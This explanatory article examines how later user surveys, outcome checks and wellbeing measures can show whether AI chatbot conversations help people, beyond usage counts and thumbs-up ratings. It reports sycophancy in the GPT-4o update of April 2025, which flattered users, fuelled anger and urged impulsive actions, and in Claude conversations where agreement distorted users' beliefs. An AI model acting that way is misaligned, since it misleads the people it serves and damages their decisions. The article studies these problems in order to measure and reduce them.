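# Later User Surveys and Outcome Checks as Evidence About AI Chatbots

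## What usage counts leave out and what later evidence can add

Later user surveys and outcome checks are ways to find out, days or months after a person talked to an AI chatbot, whether the conversation helped them. A company that runs a chatbot, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude, can easily learn a lot about how people use it because every message passes through the company's servers, but it learns much less about how much that use helped them.

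Engagement metrics and in-the-moment ratings are both easy to collect. An engagement metric is a count of use, such as active days, minutes, messages or return visits. The company takes it from the usage log, its record of when and how each person used the chatbot. An in-the-moment rating is a judgement the user gives during or right after a conversation, typically by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply.

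The same usage counts and ratings can accompany very different outcomes. Suppose Ruth opens a chatbot on 26 days out of 30, usually after eleven at night, and stays for about fifty minutes. Over the month she presses thumbs-up nine times and never presses thumbs-down. She might be caring for her father after a stroke, with late evening her only time to herself. She uses the chatbot to work through benefit forms and draw up questions for his doctors, and she submits the forms on time. Or she might be going over a quarrel with her brother, with the chatbot agreeing every night that he treated her badly. She means to stop at midnight but doesn't, and by the end of the month she is more tired and no closer to speaking to him.

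Light use is just as hard to interpret. In the log, someone who gets the right answer in two minutes and closes the app looks much like someone who gave up.

### Standing by a choice

The two Ruths might differ in what each would say about those evenings, looking back later. Reflective endorsement is a user's later, considered judgement that they stand by an interaction or a pattern of use. The idea comes from philosophy and economics and is much older than chatbots.

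In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as keep typing, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The second-order desire he cared about most is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His example is two drug addicts. Both crave the drug and take it, so a count of doses would show no difference between them, but one wants not to be moved by the craving and the other has no view on the matter.

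It is less clear why the second-order desire should take priority. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that it is only another desire. Christine Korsgaard comes closer to an answer in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer in light of who they take themselves to be, such as a parent, a friend, a member of a profession or, ultimately, a human being. An impulse passes the test if the person can still act on it after stepping back. Reflective endorsement in this sense requires more than enjoying the conversation, and most questionnaires can't fully capture it because ticking a box in a few seconds involves little of this reflection.

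Economists make a similar distinction between revealed and stated preference. Revealed preference, which dates to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, infers what people want from what they choose among the options open to them. Stated preference means asking them, which economists do when there is no purchase to observe, such as when estimating what residents would pay to keep a lake clean. The usual objection to asking is that people don't have to act on their answers, and they may misremember or give the reply that sounds respectable. But inferring preferences from choices is also unreliable, because people sometimes choose what they do not want. A company that tunes its product to raise engagement is relying on revealed preference, while a survey that asks users what they endorse on reflection relies on stated preference and has the weaknesses of that method.

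### How engagement can rise while value falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examined what happens when a platform relies on revealed preference, inferring what users want from what they do, but users have conflicting preferences. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill.

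In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and two selves share the decisions. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to that self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. If it does not, the deliberating self decides whether to leave. The deliberating self also decides whether to open the platform, knowing what the impulsive self is like.

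Four quantities settle the result:

- v is the average value of an item to the deliberating self, for as long as it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberating self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

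A session then has two phases. In the first the deliberating self is getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second the deliberating self has had enough but the impulsive self carries on, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W in lost time. Adding the phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

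expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second sum is negative, the deliberating self stays away and the session length drops to zero. In an invented example, W is 1 and v is 1.6.

| Content | q | p | Expected items per session | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
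| Past the limit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

Two of these rows have sessions of eight items, but the user gains 4.8 in one and nothing in the other. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. In the rows with q at 0.8, engagement climbs steadily as the content becomes more moreish, and then the user quits "cold turkey", which would puzzle a product team. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero gain.

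Content that hooks people is often better content too, and the model allows for that. Suppose that v rises by 0.8 times p in the example above. Value then climbs from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and engagement rises with it. Beyond that point, value falls while engagement keeps rising. A platform that kept maximising engagement would extend sessions to about eleven and a half items, where the value to the user is zero.

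The platform in this model tries only to make users happy, and it fails because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they prefer. Changing the business model would therefore not be enough to fix the problem. Information from outside the session would help, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even small amounts of additional data can help a platform work out what kind of content it is serving.

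Kleinberg and colleagues' model may not fully apply to chatbots. They had feeds in mind and assume that each item is independent of the last, but a chatbot's reply depends on the user's latest message and much of what came before it. The model also leaves out how an addictive product changes what its user later wants. Finally, they treat the deliberating self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a philosophical choice of the kind Watson questioned. Anyone who gives users' later survey answers priority over their behaviour makes the same choice.

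In the model, the deliberating self decides whether to open the platform, so a return visit means only that the user expects the visit to be worth at least the time it takes. The user who gets nothing from eight items still has no reason to stay away. Outside the model, even that expectation is doubtful, since people also open apps by reflex.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In-the-moment ratings record users' opinions, which usage counts do not, but they can also mislead. OpenAI learned this publicly after it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what would please them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see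 that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged afterwards that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

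The checks before launch did not catch the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B test, which tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users who tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

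The A/B test was unlikely to help much because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up would naturally do well on it. It is unclear how much the ratings were to blame, since OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, released several changes together, and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. Still, users' immediate approval was high enough to support the launch of a model that the company withdrew within days.

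### What developers say they aim for

Three months later, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also announced break reminders for long sessions and said it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

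In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Ruth scores very well on this engagement metric in both versions of her month. OpenAI's reasoning is sound if people are thinking clearly when they decide to return, but it is not yet known whether they are.

OpenAI sets out its intentions more fully in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI has described one section of an earlier version, "No other objectives", as a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The company revised the document on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a reorganisation around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its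 Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from it that comes very close to Frankfurt's view. According to the passage, a model that optimises for immediate approval fails people, and the model should consider how a user might respond after a chance to think, as with a user who would regret sending an angry email. Under the Spec, the model may raise the point and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its own prediction of what the user would decide as a decision already made. This limit matters for measurement too, because if a prediction of endorsement does not count as endorsement, someone has to ask the users themselves.

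*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude and plays a part in Claude's training. It describes acceptable forms of reliance as those a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and relying on Claude for that is fine. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. The document also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. In late November 2026, it was still on Anthropic's website as the final authority on Claude's intended character.

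In the January text, Askell and colleagues want people to leave their interactions with Claude "feeling better off". This is a weak test, since users of the April 2025 GPT-4o may well have left feeling better off too. The surrounding passages set a harder test, which is whether Claude serves people's long-term interests and whether they would endorse their reliance on it after reflection. Neither usage counts nor ratings can show whether Claude meets that test. The text can't show it either, as Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behaviour might not always match the ideals they describe.

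### Later evidence and what it has to support

Four kinds of evidence can capture some of what usage counts leave out. In a follow-up survey, users report later whether they still endorse a conversation or a habit of use. A wellbeing measure is a set of questions about things like life satisfaction or loneliness, which researchers repeat over weeks or months to look for change. Privacy-preserving analysis is an automated study of conversations that gives researchers only grouped results, so they can learn what kinds of conversation took place without reading any of them. In an outcome check, researchers follow up to establish what the user did after the conversation and what happened as a result.

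People will use this evidence to support three different claims that are easy to confuse. The most modest is that users approve on reflection. A follow-up survey provides direct evidence about this if the question is good and enough people answer it.

The claim that users are better off is stronger than the claim that they later approve of how they used a chatbot. If Ruth spent her nights discussing the quarrel with the chatbot, she might say a month later that she doesn't regret it because only the chatbot understood her, even though she sleeps badly and her brother has stopped calling. Conversely, a man whom a chatbot talked out of a bad loan may still resent the lecture. Showing that users are better off requires wellbeing measures or outcome checks, along with some estimate of how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

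The third claim is that the assistant has a good character, meaning stable dispositions across situations, such as honesty, care for the user and willingness to disagree. Survey answers describe users, so they support this claim less directly than the other two. A chatbot that agreed with everybody would have agreed with Ruth about her brother whether or not she was right, and in the months when she was right, she would have had good reason to be glad of it.

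## Asking users later whether they stand by an interaction

The most direct way to learn whether people stand by a conversation is to ask them after they have had time to think about it and see what came of it. But small changes in the question's wording or in what people remember can change their answers.

### What the question covers

A user might stand by one conversation, by a month of late-night use, or by using the chatbot at all. Social media companies have run surveys at all three levels for years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes what the companies had learned, drawing on public evidence, leaked documents and a one-day workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. Some of the findings rest only on what participants said at the workshop, so outsiders can't check them.

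General questions were not very sensitive to product changes. When Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. An internal document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Questions about a particular post or experience were much more sensitive. One platform also recommended a middle level, the session survey, in which people rate their last visit when they next open the app. For a chatbot, this would miss people whose experience was so bad that they never opened it again.

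A chatbot survey should ask about one conversation, and the company should pick it at random, because users would pick one that stands out. Most randomly picked conversations will be trivial, such as a request for a recipe or a line of code. A company that wants to know about advice on personal decisions therefore has to sample those conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose conversations about personal decisions make up 5% of all conversations but half of the survey. If 60% of those users stand by the conversation and 90% of the others do, the raw average is 75%, while the figure for all conversations is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90% = 88.5%. The company should probably worry about the 60%, which can't be seen from the overall figure.

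Surveys need a separate question about the user's pattern of use. Ruth, who used the chatbot on 26 nights out of 30, might stand by each conversation and still regret using it so often.

### Choosing the words

"How satisfied were you?" is the most familiar wording and the closest to a thumbs-up. People answer it largely from how the exchange felt, so a chatbot that took Ruth's side against her brother would score well. It is still worth including in some surveys, because an in-the-moment rating misses users who were satisfied but would not do it again.

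"Was it worth your time?" asks people to compare the interaction with whatever else they could have been doing, which was the W in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. In practice it is a low bar. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that this wording doesn't separate "somewhat" from "very" worth it. To spread out the high ratings, YouTube offered mostly superlatives, with options that began with "not good" and "good" and went up to "absolutely outstanding".

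"Would you do it again?" is closer to reflective endorsement because the person has to make a decision. Some situations don't recur, such as using a chatbot to write a eulogy for one's mother, so the question has to include "if you were back in the same situation". It also has to specify whether the person would know only what they knew then or also what they have learned since, because a user may have been right to trust a plausible answer that they later found out was false.

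Asking people whether they regret an interaction brings out complaints that more pleasant wordings miss. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that personalise their replies, included three statements about the personal details people had shared over five days. These said that sharing the details was the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do so again. The statements closely follow the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003 for patients looking back on medical treatment. Because the regret statement runs the opposite way to the other two, researchers can spot people who tick "agree" for all three. However, people can regret how something turned out and still think they chose well, and people who feel no regret may simply not care.

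Asking users "Would you advise a friend in your position to do the same?" has them consider someone else's case instead of their own, where they have a choice to defend. Platforms have often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. The friend question must be about what the user did, not whether they would recommend the product. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had just finished one session with a chatbot gave it an average of 7.9 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it, against 5.8 in a comparison group that used an app with no chatbot conversation. Those scores reflect what users thought of the product that day, not whether they would handle the breakup the same way again.

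### A short questionnaire

A questionnaire about one conversation could look like this. The user first reads a brief, neutral reminder of it.

1. Before you read this reminder, how well did you remember the conversation? (clearly / partly / hardly / not at all)
2. What, if anything, did you do because of it? (a sentence or two)
3. If you were back in the same situation, knowing only what you knew then, would you use the chatbot in the same way? (definitely / probably / probably not / definitely not / can't say)
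4. Would you do so knowing what you know now? (same answers)
5. Do you regret anything about the conversation or what you did afterwards? (no / a little / a lot; if so, what?)
6. If a friend were in your position, would you advise them to do what you did? (yes / it depends / no)
7. Have you checked what the chatbot told you against another source? (no / yes, it was right / yes, it was partly right / yes, it was wrong)
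8. Over the past month, have you used the chatbot more than you would like, less, or about the right amount?

The factual questions come first so that people recall what happened before they judge it. The "Can't say" option matters because people who have forgotten the conversation would otherwise have to guess. The company should report the answers to questions 3 to 6 separately, since an average would hide the differences that justify asking all of them. It should also report "definitely" separately from "probably", because people readily pick the upper half of a scale.

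A company that surveys its users should settle the wording of its questions before it sees any results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

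A few hundred answers are enough for a rough estimate. If 80% of 400 people say they would do the same again, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Detecting a small difference between two versions of a chatbot takes many more. A company needs around 6,000 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 82% at the usual 5% significance level.

### When to ask

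Suppose the chatbot drafts a message to Ruth's brother and she sends it. An hour later she remembers nearly everything and can say whether the message sounded like her, but her brother hasn't replied and she is still in the same mood. After a week she knows whether and how he replied, and perhaps what a friend thinks. After three months she knows whether she and her brother are speaking again. But by then she confuses her conversation with the chatbot with dozens of others about the same quarrel, and her father's health may have affected the relationship more than any message did.

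Most forgetting happens early. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus tested himself on lists of nonsense syllables and found that relearning a list took 44% less work than learning it the first time if he waited an hour, 25% less after six days and 21% less after a month. People remember meaningful conversations far better than that, but they tend to forget the details first. After a week, a user may remember what they decided but not the steps that led there.

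People's regrets change over time as well as fade. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found in 1994 that people tend to regret things they did when looking back over a short period, but things they failed to do when looking back over their lives. A survey after a week may therefore pick up a user's regret about sending a message, but miss their regret about spending months talking to a chatbot when they could have called a friend or relative.

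Some effects reverse over time. Facebook withheld several quality filters, including those against clickbait, from a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years, Cunningham and colleagues report. Activity is an engagement metric, not a direct measure of endorsement, but a company that had stopped measuring after a month would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

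In the breakup experiment, reports of sudden insight changed little after a week. At the session, 61.7% of chatbot users reported one, compared with 55.7% of those who answered a week later. In the comparison group, the share went from 19.3% to 22.8%. Some people who had come to think less of the session may not have answered the second time, and an insight that someone remembers could still be wrong.

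The best argument for waiting is that people judge better once they know the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) tested this idea in model training. Evaluators gave feedback after seeing simulated consequences of the assistant's advice. Models trained on that feedback served users better than models trained on immediate reactions, both in three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, and satisfaction stayed high. Simulated outcomes are simpler than real ones, and the method may work less well where one event leads to another over a long period. Still, the result suggests that the delay should depend on the subject, since a day is enough to judge advice about a recipe, but the outcome of a job application may take a month or more.

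For most personal advice, a sensible default is to survey users after a week, with a second survey at three months for larger decisions. A small group should get the questions after an hour, for comparison. The company should assign these delays at random. Otherwise, it can't tell whether late answers differ because of the delay or because different people gave them.

### What memory does to the answers

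People judge a past experience by a few of its moments rather than by their sum. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seemed to judge each trial by its worst moment and its last one, and to give little weight to how long it lasted, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. Similarly, a chatbot conversation that repeats itself for two hours without progress but ends with a kind, well-phrased paragraph may be remembered as better than it was. Asking what the person did next is less prone to this bias than asking for an overall impression.

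Hindsight bias distorts people's memory of what they expected. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, the students remembered giving higher odds than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. Similarly, Ruth is likely to remember the draft as obviously right if her brother writes back warmly, but may remember doubts she never had if he blocks her number. Questions 3 and 4 try to separate the decision from the result, but few people can fully set aside what they have since learned. A better check is to ask a sample of users at the time how they expect things to go, and to keep their answers.

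People also defend what they have chosen. In Jack Brehm's 1956 study, women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before. Some of that change may be illusory. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the pattern can appear without any change of mind, because the choice reveals a preference that the first ratings measured imprecisely. But Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson had already found a similar bias in memory: people attributed more of the good features to the option they had picked and more of the bad ones to the option they had rejected. The bias is probably strongest after decisions that involve sacrifice or can't be reversed, such as leaving a partner on a chatbot's advice, when frank survey answers matter most.

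These biases matter less when a company compares two versions of a chatbot than when it reports that 85% of users stand by their conversations, because much of the distortion affects both versions equally. The comparison is misleading if one version gets better survey answers only because it ends conversations more pleasantly.

### Who writes the reminder

After a week, many people need help recalling which conversation the survey is about. A neutral reminder gives the time, the subject, what the user asked for and how the conversation ended, in the user's own words where possible. Ruth's reminder might read: "On Tuesday night you asked for help replying to your brother about your father's care. The conversation lasted 45 minutes and ended with a draft message."

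An assistant might instead write, "Last Tuesday I helped you find the words to stand up for yourself with your brother." This describes the same evening, but it implies that the chatbot helped, the brother was in the wrong and sending the message was brave. Anyone who then answers "no" to question 3 has to reject a flattering description of themselves.

Changing one word in a question can affect what people later remember. In a 1974 study, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked another 50 the same question with "hit" instead. A week later, 16 students in the first group and 7 in the second remembered broken glass, though the film showed none. People can also defend a choice they never made. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues,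 participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photo. Participants usually failed to notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they had been given.

An assistant is a poor choice to write the reminder users see before they are asked whether they stand by a conversation, even when nobody intends to mislead. If it flattered the user or got a fact wrong in the conversation, its summary is likely to do the same, and the user then judges the conversation just after the error has been reinforced. A fixed template filled with the user's own phrases, with a link to the full transcript, is safer. A company that prefers generated summaries can measure the harm by giving half the sample the template and the other half the summary. If the share of users who stand by the conversation differs between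 the two halves, the choice of reminder is affecting the answers.

*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension that alerts chatbot users to risks, includes a good model for reminding people of an earlier answer. The follow-up survey told participants whether their trust in chatbots had gone up, gone down or stayed the same between the first and second week. It then asked what they had in mind the second time, and whether they were rating the chatbot, their experience with the extension or both. The reminder contains only a recorded fact, but someone who hears that their rating rose may still invent a reason for a change that came from a careless answer.

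### What platforms learned by asking

The clearest public comparison between what people engage with and what they say they want comes from Twitter, now X. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The chronological set provided a baseline, since an angry feed might otherwise only show that the user had chosen to follow angry people.

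Overall, participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). Among political tweets, however, they valued the ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, at least, time spent did not match what people said they wanted. The differences in what people said they wanted are small, and participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also answered soon after the extension had collected the tweets, so their answers were considered but were not later judgements.

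Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted, and it was less angry and less partisan. The improvement came almost entirely from removing posts by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. When asked what they want, people often ask for agreement. If the same holds for chatbots, asking users what kind of reply they want more of could reward sycophancy, and asking whether they stand by what they did is safer.

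A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the stated values of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 with the values their feeds promoted. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Posts the algorithm promoted ran slightly against those values (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason, since people often reply to things they object to, and X gives predicted replies far more weight than likes. They have not yet tested that explanation causally. It is still relevant to counting chatbot messages as a measure of engagement, because chatbot users do little besides reply, and a user who has to correct the same mistake repeatedly would count as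 very engaged.

Since only a small fraction of users see a survey, platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe used surveys about single posts, and one reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still improve a feed on average. In a 15-day test, Facebook cut views of misinformation by 12% by ranking political posts partly on whether users would call them worth their time. But predictions this weak are almost useless for judging whether a particular person stands by a particular conversation.

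### Approval and regret in Claude conversations

The largest study of the gap between approval and regret in chatbot use did not involve a survey. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, using a tool that gives researchers only grouped results. They looked for conversations that could leave users less in charge of their own lives, in three ways:

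- Reality distortion potential arises when the chatbot may leave someone with false beliefs, for example by confirming that a neighbour is spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when users hand over moral verdicts, such as whether they are a good person or whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion potential arises when users hand over decisions that should express their own values, for example by having the chatbot script their side of a romance.

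A small model first screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, most of them technical. A stronger model rated the remaining 110,000 or so from "none" to "severe". A high rating indicates only potential distortion, since a person can send a message the chatbot wrote and be entirely happy with it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also searched for signs that the distortion had happened, such as users acting on a false belief or writing that they regretted following the chatbot's advice.

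A separate comparison of thumbs-up rates used 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The average rate was 79.8%.

| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that it had happened | 0.048% | None detected | 0.018% |
| Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
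| Thumbs-up rate with signs that it had happened | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |

The severe rates, which come from Anthropic's own summary of the study, are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development. All of these figures are approximate. On a test set of 50 conversations, the classifier matched a human's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

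Users seem to like these conversations, at least while they are having them. They typically ask for the verdict or the script, and the chatbot provides it. Distorted beliefs came most often from sycophantic agreement and much less often from outright invention. Comparing the ratings of flagged conversations with the average has weaknesses. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Thumbs-up rates also rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. The share of conversations that were flagged rose too, so flagged conversations came disproportionately from months when users were rating everything more generously, which could explain part of the gap.

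Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of program that scores replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. Picking the replies it scored highest did not much change how often they were disempowering. Raw thumbs-up data would suggest a worse result, but this method still offers little protection against disempowering replies.

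The last row of the table shows low ratings where users had sent a message that the chatbot drafted and then regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. But the classifier relied partly on regret to identify these cases, and people who have just complained that the chatbot led them astray are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The low ratings for value judgements are even weaker evidence, because the researchers could not find a true example on which to check that classifier, and it detected nothing in the main sample.

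Nobody surveyed these users later. The counts of regret come from transcripts, so they include only people who returned to the same conversation and told the chatbot. Ruth might close the app and ring a friend after a disastrous message to her brother. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues treat their counts as a probable lower bound and recommend interviewing users in future work. The questionnaire above would reach some of the people who never went back to complain.

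Asking users later would do much less for those who came away with false beliefs. Most of them expressed continued belief, and they rated their conversations above average even when they had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs. People decide whether they stand by a conversation based on what they believe now, and in these cases some of those beliefs came from the conversation. A man who has become convinced that his colleagues are plotting against him will say that he would do the same again, that he regrets nothing and that a friend in his position should do likewise. Better wording would not change his answers, and waiting a week would help only if something in the meantime showed him that he was wrong.

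Question 7, on whether the user has checked what the chatbot told them, can separate people who tested the advice they stand by from those who merely accepted it. It can't show which of the second group are mistaken, and a user who suspects a plot may count a second chatbot's agreement as a check. To find out whether that user is right, someone has to check the facts without relying on the user's answers.

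## Measuring wellbeing over time and allowing for people who drop out

A user who wrongly believes that a chatbot gave good advice can still say whether they feel lonely or have lost interest in things they used to enjoy. Wellbeing questions are about a person's life, not the chatbot, so they can detect harm or benefit that the user has never connected with it. But the rest of the person's life also affects the answers.

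### Choosing a scale

Studies of chatbot users mostly draw on five kinds of measure.

| Measure | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." (strongly disagree to strongly agree) |
| Loneliness | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" (hardly ever / some of the time / often) |
| Depressive symptoms | Over the last two weeks, how often have you had "little interest or pleasure in doing things"? (not at all to nearly every day) |
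| Emotional dependence | "When I'm upset, I can't calm down until I have talked to the chatbot." (never to always) |
| Problematic use | "I have tried to cut down on using the chatbot and failed." (never to always) |

The item on life satisfaction comes from the Satisfaction With Life Scale, the one on loneliness from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and the one on depressive symptoms from the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire doctors use to screen for depression. The items on dependence and problematic use are invented examples of typical statements in such scales.

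Life satisfaction is the broadest measure and the hardest for a chatbot to change, because it also reflects income, health and marriage. A chatbot might more plausibly affect loneliness, for better or worse, since it can keep someone company but can also lead them to go out less. Depressive symptoms matter most for users who are already struggling. But the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, includes a question about thoughts of death and self-harm, so a company that uses it has to be ready to respond to the answers.

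Scales for dependence and problematic use are more sensitive to chatbot use because their questions are directly about it. The MIT Media Lab included both, along with loneliness and time spent with other people, in a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. People who don't use a chatbot can't answer these questions, so the scales can show that one chatbot creates more dependence than another, but not that users are worse off than non-users.

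### What validation adds

Validating a scale means testing whether it measures what its name suggests. Researchers check that people answer related items consistently, that people whose lives haven't changed get about the same score two weeks later, and that scores rise and fall with those on related scales. Ideally they also compare scores with outside evidence. Kurt Kroenke, Robert Spitzer and Janet Williams did this for the PHQ-9 in 2001 by having mental health professionals interview 580 patients who had filled it in. A score of 10 or more picked out 88% of the patients with major depression and wrongly flagged 12% of those without it.

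A company that writes its own survey questions can't compare its users' answers with those of the general public or another chatbot's users. If 79% of its users agree that they are good at working with others, nobody can say whether that is high, because nobody has asked those other groups the same question. Answers also depend on wording, so two companies that each wrote their own questions can't compare results, even if both call what they measured "capability". The same problem affects a scale that researchers adapt by replacing "my partner" or "Facebook" with "the chatbot", because the evidence for the original version doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

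Researchers sometimes need to write their own survey questions, because no established scale measures whether people use AI on purpose or out of habit. A sensible study would use established scales where they exist and write new questions only for what those scales don't cover.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

With a single survey, researchers can compare heavy users with light users. If they survey the same people again, they can also check whether each person's wellbeing changed when their use did. The two comparisons can give opposite results, as in this invented example, where loneliness is scored from 3 to 9.

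| | March: hours a week | March: loneliness | September: hours a week | September: loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Omar | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Ruth and Omar each became less lonely as their chatbot use went up. In both months Ruth used the chatbot more than Omar and was lonelier, but this need not mean that chatbots make people lonely. She may have been lonelier to begin with, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more.

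Much of the early evidence compares different people. According to Harvard Kennedy School, research led by Roy Perlis of Harvard Medical School found that American adults who used AI more also had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and related their wellbeing to how they used it. Surveying people only once can't show whether the use or the low mood came first.

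Following the same people over time removes the influence of whatever stays constant about them, such as temperament or childhood, but not of things that change, such as a new job or a father's stroke. Random assignment deals with those changes. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some of their 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks and found that loneliness fell slightly.

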